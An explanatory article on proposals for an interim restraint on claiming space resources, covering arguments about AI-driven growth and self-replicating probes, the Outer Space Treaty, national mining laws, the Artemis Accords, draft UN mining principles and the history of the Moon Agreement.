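# Interim restraint on space resource claims and self-replicating probes

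## What restraint on space claims means and why it is proposed

An interim restraint on space claims is a rule against claiming or using resources beyond Earth that lasts only until people have made a fuller decision about them. A small number of philosophers and researchers argue for one. They worry that a state, company or AI developer could take so much matter, energy or territory in space, so quickly, that later decisions by the rest of humanity would make little difference. Governments have accepted similar restraints before, agreeing to leave alone, reserve or share resources in orbit, at sea and in Antarctica. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, a profile by a non-profit that gives career advice, estimates that 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance and that fewer than five research it with the distant future in view.

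### The terms

Space resources are matter, energy and useful locations beyond Earth, such as lunar ice, metal in asteroids, positions in orbit, sunlight and other star systems. Most have no owner, and most have no practical use yet.

Appropriation means taking something for oneself and excluding others from it, whether by legal claim, use or occupation. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national appropriation of celestial bodies, but a company that covered a good site with solar panels could keep everyone else out without claiming to own the ground.

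Lock-in occurs when a state of affairs becomes practically impossible to reverse. The United States constitution is a mild example of how an early choice can persist, having survived while the country's population grew more than 100-fold. Under full lock-in, nobody could amend the arrangement even if everybody came to regret it.

A self-replicating probe is a spacecraft that would build copies of itself from material it finds and send them onward. Nobody has built one. Engineers also call it a von Neumann probe, after the mathematician John von Neumann. 80,000 Hours compares it to an acorn, which turns earth and sunlight into an oak that drops more acorns.

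### How much is out there

Sunlight gives the simplest measure of scale. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, according to an astronomy page at UNLV, the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. At Earth's distance that light arrives at about 1,360 watts per square metre, a figure from NASA Earth Observatory. Earth blocks sunlight as a flat disc of the same radius would, so the area that counts is π times the radius squared, or roughly 1.3 × 10¹⁴ square metres (Bad Astronomy's *BAN #333* works through the same sum with rounder numbers). Multiplying the two gives about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts for the whole planet. Then:

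3.8 × 10²⁶ W ÷ 1.7 × 10¹⁷ W ≈ 2.2 × 10⁹

For every watt of sunlight that reaches Earth, about two billion go elsewhere.

### Two reasons for early rules

The philosopher William MacAskill wrote *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) for Forethought, a research group that studies how society might handle very capable AI. In it, he gives two reasons to care about space rules now.

One reason for restraint concerns power on Earth. A country or company with a temporary technical lead could reach the unowned resources of the solar system first, build industry with them, and use that industry to reach more. Rivals confined to Earth could not keep up, so the leader's material superiority would become permanent. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, add that this could happen without military action and without making anyone else poorer in absolute terms.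 They compare it to Russia, which multiplied its territory 50-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, partly through better military technology, and still owes much of its power to that land. The parallel is loose, since Russia took inhabited land by force, but it shows that a territorial advantage can outlast the technological lead that helped win it.

Restraint on space claims might come too late to protect an actor's rivals, because an actor that grew fast enough on Earth could dominate them before it needed anything from space. By MacAskill and Moorhouse's figures, humanity produces energy equal to only about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, and capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2% of the oceans or deserts would raise energy use 100-fold. The argument for restraint is strongest where several powers grow at similar speeds on Earth and one of them gets off the planet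 first.

MacAskill's other reason is that almost all the resources anyone will ever use lie outside the solar system, so how people divide them up, or decline to, could shape events for a very long time. MacAskill and Moorhouse count about 10 billion reachable galaxies with around 100 billion stars each. They calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. They also think that a settled star system would be easier to defend than to attack. If so, whoever arrived first could stay indefinitely, and the first allocation of stars would be permanent.

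The argument depends heavily on that claim about defence, which nobody can currently test. If attackers had the advantage instead, early settlement would do less to determine who controls space later, though it might also lead to more fighting. Either way, MacAskill thinks the present default is poor. He thinks it reasonably likely that space resources will be allocated by "seizers keepers", in which the first country or company to grab a resource keeps it.

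### Why the choice could come within years

MacAskill and Moorhouse think star travel may become a problem this century because they expect an intelligence explosion. In this scenario, AI systems do research, including research on better AI, and progress speeds up enormously.

Their argument starts from growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. For AI, they multiply two trends from early 2025. The cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing hardware available for running models was growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends would let the population of AI researchers grow about 25-fold a year. While AI contributes little to research, this growth barely affects total research effort. Once AI systems together match the research output of all human scientists, the total soon grows at nearly the AI rate.

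MacAskill and Moorhouse then ask how much research effort would have to grow to fit a century of technical progress into ten years. Research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, and a thousand researchers working in parallel achieve less than a thousand times what one does. Allowing for both effects, they estimate that effort would have to grow 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. They raise the requirement to 10,000-fold to allow for experiments and laboratory equipment, which thinking alone cannot speed up. Their conservative scenario, in which AI research effort grows fivefold a year, exceeds even this requirement by a wide margin.

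The last step is growth in physical industry. If robots can do nearly all skilled manual work, factories can build more factories without waiting for human labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that industrial output could then double every few years or even every few months. Such industry could spread off Earth and, soon afterwards, launch probes to other stars. MacAskill guesses that widespread settlement would begin only a short time, perhaps a few years, after decision-makers recognised that it was coming.

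The case for urgency depends on this premise, which is disputed. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves put the chance that AI-driven software research would keep accelerating itself at roughly even, and they concede that returns from building larger models might fall. 80,000 Hours, which is sympathetic, calls the scenario of fast probes and early lock-in "a very speculative case". MacAskill also reports that the people who would have to negotiate space rules do not seriously discuss large-scale expansion, presumably because they consider it extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years. If they are right, there is plenty of time, and the argument about distant stars is still a reason for care but not for hurry. If expansion comes sooner than they expect, they will probably find out too late to draft a treaty at the usual pace.

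### What the time would be for

The best-known proposal for using the time a restraint would provide is the long reflection. MacAskill was discussing it in interviews in 2018, and Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, set it out in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In Ord's proposal, humanity first reduces the risk of its own destruction to a very low level, then takes its time to consider which kind of future would be best, and only afterwards makes irreversible changes. The blog post *Reading List Preview* (2022) reproduces Ord's statement of the aim. Ideally, people would reach the true answer, if moral questions have one. Failing that, they would look for the answer that an ideal process of reflection would converge on or, if convergence proved impossible, for "the best possible conciliation between the remaining perspectives". In an endnote, Ord considers deals in which rival worldviews divide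 the galaxies between them.

Nobody knows how long this would take. Ord suggests "centuries (or more)". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* collects other estimates, including "perhaps tens of thousands of years" from Hilary Greaves and colleagues and perhaps a million years from MacAskill in 2018. By contrast, the essay *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI systems might do more of the necessary thinking in a few years than humans could in 1,000. It also notes that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal. The length matters a lot to anyone designing a restraint, because states have negotiated ten-year moratoriums (agreed suspensions of an activity) but nobody has kept one for 1,000 years.

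Some critics of the long reflection, cited in the *Long reflection* entry, point out that making humanity safe would itself require large, irreversible decisions about space settlement and global government, the same decisions the reflection is supposed to inform. The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *‘Long reflection’ is crazy bad idea*, rejects the proposal outright. *Reading List Preview* takes up Ord's comparison with the Renaissance, in which most people alive at the time took no part, and raises the concern that those who join the discussion will decide for those who do not.

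An interim restraint on space claims is more modest than the long reflection. It can begin before humanity is safe, and it keeps only one class of decisions open. It also has the narrower purpose of keeping deliberation separate from competition. Rivals tend to adopt whatever habits, allies and technologies help them win, and these may not be the ones they would choose on reflection. They could stop competing until they had worked out what they wanted, but that would mean halting most economic growth as well as war. Alternatively, they could keep competing but make sure that the winner does not get to decide the outcome of their deliberation. Postponing claims to space resources, the largest prize, is a partial version of both. Agreeing early also helps, because a bargain is easier to reach while nobody knows who will win.

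In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *The Precipice* (2020), Ord said that if one country held off, others might run ahead, and he recommended against campaigning to slow technical progress. A restraint on claims would let rocketry and AI research continue. It would still face a similar problem, because a state with a big enough lead might no longer see any reason to keep its word.

### Forms a restraint could take

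In his Forethought essay, MacAskill lists several kinds of rule and three zones where they might apply: the orbits around Earth, the rest of the solar system, and everything beyond it. Most kinds could apply in any zone.

| Form | How it works | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Nobody may own or use a stated type or quantity of resource | No ownership claims on other star systems |
| Approval requirement | A claim or use needs the consent of a group of states first | Mining on the Moon or asteroids above a set tonnage |
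| Norm | States and companies follow a practice without a legal duty to do so | A voluntary ceiling on the number of objects each operator puts into orbit |
| If-then trigger | The rule lies dormant until a stated event | Limits on solar-system industry that begin when the space economy reaches 1% of the size of Earth's |
| Expiry date | The rule lapses unless the parties renew it | A 20-year hold on voyages beyond the solar system |

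The 1% threshold and the 20-year period are MacAskill's figures. A restraint can also combine the forms, such as a ban that begins at a trigger and ends on a set date. MacAskill cites Intelsat, the international body that built the first global network of communications satellites, as a precedent for expiry. Its founders signed interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Making the first agreements temporary helped to win over countries other than the United States.

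Triggers and expiry dates also have weaknesses. Economists could try to measure the space economy, but MacAskill's other suggested trigger, the start of an intelligence explosion, has no agreed definition, and the country where it started might prefer not to disclose it. A fixed expiry date can fall in the middle of the race it was supposed to prevent. MacAskill mentions a variation in which a law ends after the world has done a certain amount of computation, so it would end sooner if computation sped up.

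MacAskill suggests adding a clause to new space laws or treaties that would make travel beyond the solar system conditional on international agreement, or on proof that the purpose is scientific. He thinks such a clause might meet little resistance today. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* instead proposes putting a supervising AI on each departing craft, which might mean delaying launches. 80,000 Hours suggests that distant questions could be easier to agree on because any one nation is less likely than humanity as a whole to still exist when the gains arrive, so it gives up less by being generous. It admits that this may not hold in practice, and warns that serious delay may need more agreement among states than anyone can get. MacAskill thinks it likely that the world will not choose to delay.

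### Five questions for any restraint

Treaties in force and proposals on paper can both look stronger than they are. The same five questions help in judging either.

1. What exactly does the rule restrain? A ban on claiming the Moon may leave people free to mine it.
2. Who agreed to it? A rule that binds only countries without rockets has little effect on those that have them.
3. When did they agree, relative to the point at which the activity became feasible? Parties give up less when nobody can yet do the thing in question, though they may also think less carefully about what they are signing.
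4. How would anyone see a breach? Other states can watch a launch from Earth, but they would have a harder time inspecting a factory on an asteroid.
5. What happens to a violator? The answer may be a legal penalty, the loss of partners or markets, retaliation, or nothing.

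## The ban on national appropriation and the laws that permit mining

The Outer Space Treaty is the most widely accepted restraint on claims in space. The United States, the Soviet Union and the United Kingdom opened it for signature in January 1967, two and a half years before anyone landed on the Moon, when neither superpower could be sure of getting there first. Each gave up the chance to claim the Moon in return for knowing that its rival could not claim it either. More than 110 countries have joined, including every country active in space, according to Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024). The treaty's ban on national appropriation has no expiry date, so it is more than an interim restraint. But it leaves open the large question of whether someone who may not own the Moon may own what they dig out of it.

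### Three articles of the treaty

Article I makes outer space free for all states to explore and use on an equal basis and guarantees free access to all areas of celestial bodies. It also requires states to explore and use space for the benefit of all countries, whatever their level of development, and calls this activity "the province of all mankind". It gives no formula for sharing the benefits. Governments have read the benefit requirement as anything from an aspiration to a duty to hand over part of the proceeds.

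Article II bars states from appropriating outer space, the Moon or any other celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, "or by any other means". On Earth, a state that occupied land for long enough could often gain title to it. The builder of a Moon base gains no title to the ground, however long the base stands, but still owns the base.

Article VI makes each government answerable to other governments for what its companies do in space, and requires it to authorise and continually supervise them. If a Luxembourg company fenced off a crater, other states would take their complaint to Luxembourg. Most space lawyers conclude that a company cannot own land on a celestial body either, because a state that recognised its title would be appropriating the land indirectly. In the one well-known test, Gregory Nemitz, an American, registered a claim to the asteroid Eros and billed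 NASA $20 for parking when its probe landed there in 2001. NASA and the State Department rejected the bill, and the US courts dismissed his lawsuit.

The treaty has no inspectors and no court of its own. A state that suspects a breach can protest or ask for consultations, and it can go to the International Court of Justice only if the other state agrees.

### Who owns what a miner digs up

Supporters of mining compare it to fishing on the high seas, which no state may own, although a fishing crew owns its catch. On this view, Article II bans the appropriation of places but not of material removed from them. Article I also grants freedom to use the Moon, which would be worth little if it did not include drinking the Moon's water or burning its hydrogen. State practice supports this view too. Apollo astronauts brought back 382 kilograms of rock and soil, which the United States treats as its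 property. The Soviet Union gave three small lunar fragments to the widow of the rocket designer Sergei Korolev, and they were sold at auction in New York in 1993, apparently without protest from any state.

Opponents reply that "by any other means" must cover something beyond sovereignty, use and occupation, and that extraction is the obvious candidate. They argue that it would be odd for the treaty to forbid occupying a patch of ice, which the occupier can later leave to others, but allow melting and selling it, which permanently excludes everyone else. They add that property rights come from states, so a state cannot grant its companies title to lunar ice when it has no title itself.

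The drafting history may also support the opponents. Badreddine (2025) examines what newly decolonised states intended when governments drafted Article II, and finds that present debates have moved far from the agenda those states proposed for space law. This is evidence of the article's purpose, but the intentions of some negotiators do not bind the others unless the text reflects them.

The argument about granting title is probably the weaker of the two against mining. Governments recognise a trawler owner's title to the catch without owning the sea, and could presumably recognise a miner's title to ice in the same way. The argument from permanence is harder to answer, because fish breed and ice deposits do not. States have also limited high-seas fishing with quotas and conservation duties, and for minerals on the deep seabed they chose a different regime, with shared benefits. So even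 if the fishing analogy holds, it supports a regulated right to extract better than it supports an unlimited one.

International law allows later practice to settle what a treaty means only where the practice shows that the parties agree, and they do not yet agree on mining. The main forum for the argument is the United Nations Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space (COPUOS), which takes decisions by consensus. At its 2025 session, some members argued that national mining laws violate Article II, while others defended them as lawful and necessary for innovation, according to the National Space Society's *COPUOS 2025 Report* (2025). The European Society of International Law's *Space Mining in Practice* also describes the legality of mining as "highly controversial among states and experts alike".

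### Four national laws and an executive order

Some governments have not waited for agreement. Badreddine counts four states whose laws legalise extraction.

| Country | Measure | What it allows | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Act of 2015 | Citizens may possess, own, transport, use and sell the space resources they obtain | Respect for US international obligations |
| Luxembourg | Law of 2017 | Companies may own space resources | A minister's written authorisation, open only to companies based in Luxembourg |
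| United Arab Emirates | Law of 2019 | Permit holders may acquire and trade space resources | Terms that the Cabinet lays down |
| Japan | Act of 2021 | Licence holders own what they extract and take into their possession | An activity plan that the government approves and normally publishes |

The American act came first, and it states that the United States does not assert sovereignty over, or ownership of, any celestial body. Durrani sets out conflicting interpretations of the act's phrase "space resources obtained". Because Congress defined a space resource as material still in its natural place, the phrase could be read broadly to mean that a company obtains ore when it surveys a deposit and sets up equipment around it. That would come close to owning the deposit. On the narrow reading, the company owns nothing until it has the ore in a container, which is much easier to reconcile with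 Article II.

The French text of Luxembourg's law describes space resources as "susceptibles d'appropriation", or open to appropriation, which is awkward because the treaty bans "national appropriation" of outer space. Luxembourg's position therefore depends on separating resources from space, and a private owner from the nation that licenses it. At a meeting in April 2026, transcribed in the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, Legal Subcommittee, 65th session*, Luxembourg's delegate defended the law as a clear framework for authorising and overseeing private operators that also reaffirms the state's responsibility. This defence appeals to Article VI, but the government's supervision of its miners does not establish that they may own what they mine.

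President Trump went further in an executive order of April 2020, which declares that the United States does not view outer space as a "global commons". The order also rejects the Moon Agreement, a little-ratified 1979 treaty that treats lunar resources as a common heritage, and tells the secretary of state to object if anyone presents that agreement as customary law. The order could not change the country's duties under the Outer Space Treaty, but it directed diplomats to seek statements and arrangements with other governments in support of private recovery of resources. The Artemis Accords roughly achieved this six months later.

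NASA also tried to set a precedent for space resources by offering to buy lunar samples in September 2020, according to the chapter *Space Mining*. It chose four bids, the cheapest for $1. Each company would collect some lunar soil, photograph it and transfer the title to NASA while the soil was still on the Moon. ispace, a Japanese firm with one of these contracts, received the first licence under Japan's act in 2022, but its lander crashed in April 2023 before it could collect anything.

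In *Space Resources in the Evolutionary Course of Space Lawmaking*, the lawyer Brian Israel treats the American act as a symptom of a change in how space law is made and who makes it, which interests him more than the act's content. The list of countries with such laws is growing, and Mak's *Redefining the Rules for a New Generation of National Laws and Agreements* places Italy's space law of June 2025 in the same movement. This is a bad sign for an interim restraint, because each government that licenses miners gives companies and investors a reason to oppose a later pause. National laws could also help a restraint, because a government that already licenses miners has officials and procedures it could use to carry out an agreed limit.

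### The Artemis Accords

The Artemis Accords are non-binding principles for civil space exploration that the United States and seven other countries signed in October 2020. They had 63 signatories after Latvia and Jordan joined in April 2026, according to El Dispensador's *Principles for a Safe, Peaceful, and Prosperous Future in Space* (2026), a blog post that reproduces a NASA notice. China and Russia, which plan their own joint lunar station, have not signed.

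The signatories affirm that extracting space resources "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". The word "inherently" leaves open the possibility that some extraction might, but the signatories do not specify which. They also commit to informing the UN secretary-general and the public about their extraction.

The accords also provide for safety zones, which are areas around an operation where another party's activities could cause harmful interference. The state that runs the operation announces the zone and coordinates with anyone who wants to work inside it. The zone's size should be based on accepted engineering principles and change as the work changes, and the zone ends when the operation ends. The signatories promise to respect free access to all areas of celestial bodies, so a safety zone is formally a request for coordination and gives no right to keep others out.

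There are good physical reasons for such zones. The Moon has no air to slow the dust that a landing rocket throws up, so it travels a long way. When Apollo 12 landed about 160 metres from the Surveyor 3 probe in 1969, its exhaust sandblasted the probe.

### How a safety zone could keep others off a patch of ice

Conflict is most likely at the Moon's south pole. *Does International Space Law Permit the Prioritisation of Scientific Resource Activities* (Ünüvar, 2025) describes growing competition there between scientific and commercial interests over possible deposits of water ice, which researchers want to study and planners of future missions want to use.

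Suppose one of these deposits is a kilometre across and holds 20,000 tonnes of recoverable ice. A company lands beside it, starts mining 1,000 tonnes a year and, with its government's approval, announces a safety zone with a radius of two kilometres. The zone covers about 12.6 square kilometres and includes the whole deposit, which covers about 0.8.

A second country now wants to land there, either to mine or to drill an undisturbed core for research. Nobody has claimed the ground, and Article I gives the second country free access. But its landing could spray dust onto the company's equipment, and Article IX of the treaty requires states to show due regard for one another's activities and to consult before they risk harmful interference. The company can reasonably raise a safety objection to every proposed landing date, and few insurers would cover a mission that ignored one, so the second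 country waits. The zone is temporary, as the accords require, but it lasts 20 years, until the ice has run out.

In this example the company owns only the ice it removes, never the deposit, but it still ends up with all the ice. The second country could work alongside it if the zone were 300 metres wide and moved with the digging, or if the company had to leave half the ice untouched. Neither the treaty nor the accords contain such a rule. Governments already take the possibility of exclusion seriously. In a July 2025 directive on a nuclear reactor for the Moon, NASA's acting administrator, Sean Duffy, warned that the first country to place one there could declare a keep-out zone and hinder American plans. He gave this as a reason to hurry, which is the opposite of what an interim restraint is meant to encourage.

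### The draft principles at the United Nations

COPUOS has been trying since 2021 to produce common principles for mining. Its working group is to write "initial recommended principles" by 2027, according to the UN Office for Outer Space Affairs page *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities*. The full committee would then have to agree by consensus, and the General Assembly might adopt the result as a resolution. The process would not create a binding treaty or stop a government from licensing a mine in the meantime.

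The latest text is a consolidated draft that the group's chair, the Australian law professor Steven Freeland, prepared for a meeting on 24 September 2026. Ünüvar (2026), in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS*, explains that it selects, combines or removes the alternatives in earlier drafts, some of which had so many square brackets that outsiders could barely follow them. Ünüvar writes that the draft shows which wording states are starting to agree on, although they may still revise it. The 2025 drafts record the choices that negotiators had to make.

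COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025) repeated the treaty's ban on national appropriation and applied it to mining. Miners would have to preserve free access to all areas, and nothing in the principles would authorise such appropriation. The question of whether miners may own what they extract went into a second part, for provisions on which the working group lacked a common understanding. One possible clause there adopted the Artemis Accords' position that extraction is not inherently appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) shows that the clause was still in dispute in October 2025.

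*Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (Freeland and Ahmed, July 2025) included an opposing proposal, a bracketed line for the preamble that described space resources, as an object of legal regulation, as "an integral part of outer space". If ice is part of outer space, Article II's ban on appropriating outer space arguably covers the ice as well.

**Benefit sharing.** The March 2025 draft repeated the general duty to act in the interests of all states but gave no shares or percentages. Only the disputed part of the draft included the ideas that governments might later develop rules for distributing benefits and that other states and scientists might receive a portion of the extracted material. By July, a member had proposed that states explore cooperation mechanisms "under United Nations auspices" to promote equitable sharing. Another proposal asked states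 to consider a special international body to ensure that miners comply with the law.

The first draft asked states to prioritize scientific missions that promote the interests of all humankind, and mining that supports those missions. In July, the heading had "Prioritization" in brackets, with "Freedom" and "Involvement" as alternatives. A disputed clause would have stopped commercial mining from interfering with existing scientific work, which would have protected a research team that reached the ice before the miners but not one that arrived after them.

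Another disputed clause would have let states set up temporary safety zones after notifying other states. A related disputed clause would have required states to announce mining in advance, whereas the undisputed text required information only during mining. Advance notice would matter a great deal to an interim restraint because other states can object to a plan more easily than to a working mine.

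The definition of a space resource may matter as much as any of these. A bracketed phrase in both drafts excluded satellite orbits, radio spectrum and solar energy. If that phrase were kept, the principles would cover a lunar water plant but not the collection of the Sun's output.

The timetable is tight. In April 2026 Freeland told the Legal Subcommittee, in another United Nations transcript, that the group would aim for consensus by 2027 and hold up to six meetings before the subcommittee's next session, which Ünüvar dates to April 2027. But Martinez (2026), in *COPUOS at a turning point*, describes how the full committee could not adopt its own report when it met in June 2026. That left the committee without an agreed schedule for 2027. Italy, which holds the chair, was to seek agreement on one at the General Assembly in October.

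One obstacle in June was a disagreement over what to call the main beneficiaries of benefit sharing. The United States had rejected the term "developing countries" in favour of "countries in special situations", and China and several other delegations refused to drop the old wording. COPUOS now has 110 members, any of which can block a decision. Since they cannot agree on the term, they are unlikely to agree soon on how much the beneficiaries should get.

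### Whether to leave the treaty or keep a commons

Some advocates of space settlement would rather see states leave the treaty, which they can do on one year's written notice. These advocates argue that nobody will spend billions on a mine or a town without secure title to the ground, that frontier societies on Earth prospered once settlers could own, sell and mortgage land, and that rules from 1967 reflect a world with two space powers and no private launch companies. ESIL's article explains that investors ask for legal certainty before they commit money, and cites an estimate from Asterank, an asteroid database, that the ten most cost-effective asteroids would yield a profit of $1.5 trillion. Such estimates should carry little weight, since large deliveries of a metal would drive down its price.

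Investment in space mining may not require ownership of the ground. Oil companies drill offshore under leases, and satellite operators spend billions on satellites in orbits they do not own. A miner needs to know that nobody will interfere for a certain number of years and that buyers will get good title to the product. Limited, exclusive rights of use could provide both assurances without ownership, but Article II prevents any single state from granting them.

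The case for keeping space a commons rests partly on fairness and partly on security. At the April 2026 meeting, the Czech delegate wanted transparency, non-appropriation and benefit sharing to remain central to any framework. Indonesia asked for equitable access and for suitable agreements before exploration begins. Countries without rockets have an obvious interest in these positions, but space powers also have reasons to stay in the Outer Space Treaty. If a government left to claim lunar territory, its rivals would have no duty under the treaty to respect the claim, and it might have to defend the territory by force. It would also give up the treaty's ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. For MacAskill, who fears that space will be allocated by "seizers keepers", ending Article II would remove the main legal obstacle to that outcome.

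If anyone may take material without limit and nobody may own its source, each miner has a reason to take it quickly. Keeping the treaty unchanged would therefore prevent a race for territory but might still permit one for material.

### Consuming a whole asteroid

The permission to extract could allow a miner to use up an entire asteroid. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across has a volume of about 520,000 cubic metres and, at two tonnes per cubic metre, a mass of roughly a million tonnes. A plant that processed 300 tonnes a day would use it up in less than ten years.

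The United States and the other Artemis signatories favour a reading under which the company may own each load once it has removed it. Neither the treaty nor the American act limits how much it may take, and the act expressly covers resources found "on or within" an asteroid. A company that removed the whole asteroid, load by load, would therefore own all of it, and no celestial body would be left for anyone to claim. A lawyer could object that this is the most complete form of appropriation "by means of use" and that it destroys the free access guaranteed by Article I. The objection is strong, but the treaty does not specify how much removal counts as appropriation. Some lawyers avoid the problem by arguing that a rock small enough to move is not a celestial body, a term the treaty does not define.

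On the strict reading, by contrast, the project is illegal from the first load that the company keeps. That reading would protect the asteroid, but it would also forbid an astronaut's refuelling stop, which few governments with space programmes are likely to accept. The dispute has been about whether anyone may own extracted material, while an interim restraint on large-scale claims would have to specify how much they may own. No court has ruled on either reading, and no company has yet mined an asteroid commercially.

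In 2025, the first COPUOS draft included a possible clause asking states to avoid depleting an area's resources or destroying a celestial body, but the group had no common understanding on it. Another clause, in the less disputed part, asked states to restore mined areas to their original condition "to the greatest extent practicable". Nobody can restore an asteroid after turning it into fuel and building materials. A strict reader could conclude that the clause rules out such a project, but a company would reply that restoration was never practicable and proceed.

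## The Moon and the deep seabed as property of all humankind

Governments can avoid some disputes over who owns mined material by agreeing in advance that everyone has a stake in it. They have tried this for the Moon and the deep seabed through a principle called the common heritage of humankind. An area under this principle belongs to no state, and states must share the benefits of exploiting it. Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed the idea for the seabed at the General Assembly in 1967. McGill University's *The Moon Agreement*, a commentary by two space lawyers, explains that common heritage allows exploitation only under rules set by the international community as a whole.

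Somebody then has to write and apply those rules. The Moon Agreement of 1979 left that job for later. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 gave it to the International Seabed Authority, a Jamaica-based organisation that acts as a kind of trustee for seabed minerals.

### Article 11 of the Moon Agreement

The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979) applies only within the solar system, to every celestial body except Earth. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources "the common heritage of mankind" and sets out the consequences of that status rather incompletely.

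Under the Moon Agreement, no state, organisation, company or person may own the Moon's surface, its subsurface or "natural resources in place". Roberts Owen, the US State Department's legal adviser, testified in July 1980 that negotiators added the words "in place" so that a miner could own material after removing it. His testimony appears in the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *The Moon Treaty* (1980). The Outer Space Treaty has no equivalent phrase, so the Moon Agreement, though stricter overall, gives miners a clearer right on this point.

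Article 11 also obliges the parties to set up an international regime for exploitation "as such exploitation is about to become feasible". One of the regime's main purposes must be to share the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and for countries that have contributed to exploring the Moon. The shares need not be equal, and the two groups will often want opposite things. Negotiators could use this wording to defend a levy on lunar water of either 5% or 50%.

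The agreement does not define "about to become feasible" or appoint anyone to decide when that moment has come. But once it has been in force for five years, a third of the parties can request a review conference, which must consider the mining regime and goes ahead if a majority concur. With 17 parties today, six would have to request it and nine would have to agree. Owen expected a conference on the regime within 15 to 30 years, between 1995 and 2010, but none has taken place. The International Institute of Space Law's *The role of the Moon Agreement in the governance of lunar activities* (2024) argues that American and Chinese plans for lunar bases make this the time to start, and questions why the parties have taken no steps.

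### Whether mining has to wait for the regime

If the parties must create a regime before mining becomes feasible, it seems natural to conclude that nobody may mine until they have done it. According to McGill University's commentary, this reading is possible, and the International Institute of Space Law reads the agreement to mean that commercial use must follow the future regime. Some of the agreement's strongest opponents read it the same way. Leigh Ratiner, a Washington lawyer, warned Congress that commercial exploitation "must await a new international agreement" (Ratiner, 1979, *Moon Treaty Attacked in Testimony to House*).

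Owen disagreed. He testified that American delegates had insisted almost from the start of the negotiations that there would be no moratorium, and that the others had acquiesced. The parties promised only to negotiate in good faith, and a state that disliked the resulting regime could stay out of it and carry on mining. Martin Menter, an attorney who analysed the agreement at the time, also concluded that states could authorise mining in the interim. Seven of the parties came close to this view in the United Nations' *Joint statement on the benefits of adherence to the Agreement* (2008). They wrote that the agreement does not rule out any form of public or private exploitation compatible with common heritage, but added that they were not giving an authoritative interpretation.

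Owen's legal argument was probably the stronger one, because it is hard to infer a ban on an entire industry from a duty to negotiate. But his evidence is weaker than he made it sound, since the silence of other delegations is not the same as their agreement. Article 11 also requires all resource activities to be compatible with the purposes of the future regime, including equitable sharing. A party that let its companies strip the best deposits before the conference met would have trouble reconciling that with its obligations.

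A treaty can also delay mining without forbidding it. A company that needs 15 years to develop a lunar mine would have to invest without knowing what levy it would owe or whether the eventual regime would let it continue. Senators Frank Church and Jacob Javits, the two leading members of the Foreign Relations Committee, put this objection to the secretary of state in October 1979. According to Multinational Monitor (1980), they thought the agreement could amount to a moratorium on private investment. Owen replied that the legal uncertainty would exist whether or not the United States joined.

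Events since then offer him some support. The United States never joined, so its companies have been free of the agreement's obligations for more than 45 years, yet none has mined the Moon. Cost explains this better than law does. L5 News' *Moon Treaty Hearings* (1980) reported that Robert Frosch, then NASA's administrator, told the same hearings that extraction was technically possible but far too expensive, and described his attitude to the agreement as "massive indifference".

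### The campaign against American ratification

Ratiner represented the L-5 Society, a group of some 3,500 people who wanted humans to live and work in space. He was an unusually well-informed opponent, having spent four years as the principal American negotiator on seabed resources. He argued that the seabed talks had already shown what common heritage would mean. In 1970 the General Assembly had applied the phrase to the ocean floor in a declaration whose principles, he told the House subcommittee, were "virtually twins" of Article 11. Over the next nine years, negotiators had turned that declaration into a draft treaty under which an international body would control all mining, limit production and answer to an assembly with one vote per country. He saw no reason to expect anything different for the Moon. He also pointed out that several official translations use "patrimony" for "heritage",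 and that in most of the world patrimony means property.

The State Department answered that Article 11 ties the meaning of common heritage to the agreement itself, so a conference about the Moon could design something quite unlike the seabed regime. Owen told senators that the United States had been the first to propose the phrase in the active negotiations. Ratiner thought this legal freedom would matter little if most of the delegates arrived believing they already knew what the words meant. His political forecast was reasonable in 1980 but looks worse now, because in 1994 governments rewrote the seabed regime and removed much of what he had objected to.

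His side still won. United Technologies, an aerospace conglomerate, took out newspaper advertisements warning that the agreement would have the effect of "socializing the moon", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Moon Treaty' seen bar to private role in space*. Members of Congress objected too, and President Carter ordered a task force to reexamine the agreement, Time reported in *Moon treaty stirs a storm*. At the July 1980 hearings, Owen said not to expect a decision until the following year. Ronald Reagan was president by then, and no president since has signed the agreement.

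L5 News gave the society all the credit for the delay, but Ratiner's own office supplied that report, so the claim deserves some skepticism. Aerospace and mining companies were also lobbying, and the US government may not have cared much about the treaty. McGill University's commentary quotes a declassified 1971 memorandum from the National Reconnaissance Office, the American spy satellite agency, which describes the Soviet proposal for a Moon treaty as largely "a time consumer" for COPUOS and records that the United States would support it. One intelligence memorandum is weak evidence about eight years of diplomacy, and Owen described American aims that seem sincere, such as securing the right to own extracted material. However, the Soviet Union did not join the treaty either, even though it had proposed one.

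### Seventeen parties and one withdrawal

The agreement came into force in July 1984, after Austria became the fifth state to ratify it. The United Nations' *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon*, the official record of its status, lists 17 parties, and Fukushima (2026) gives the same number. The parties include Australia, Mexico, the Netherlands, Pakistan and Türkiye. The United States, Russia and China are not parties. France and India signed in the early 1980s but never ratified it.

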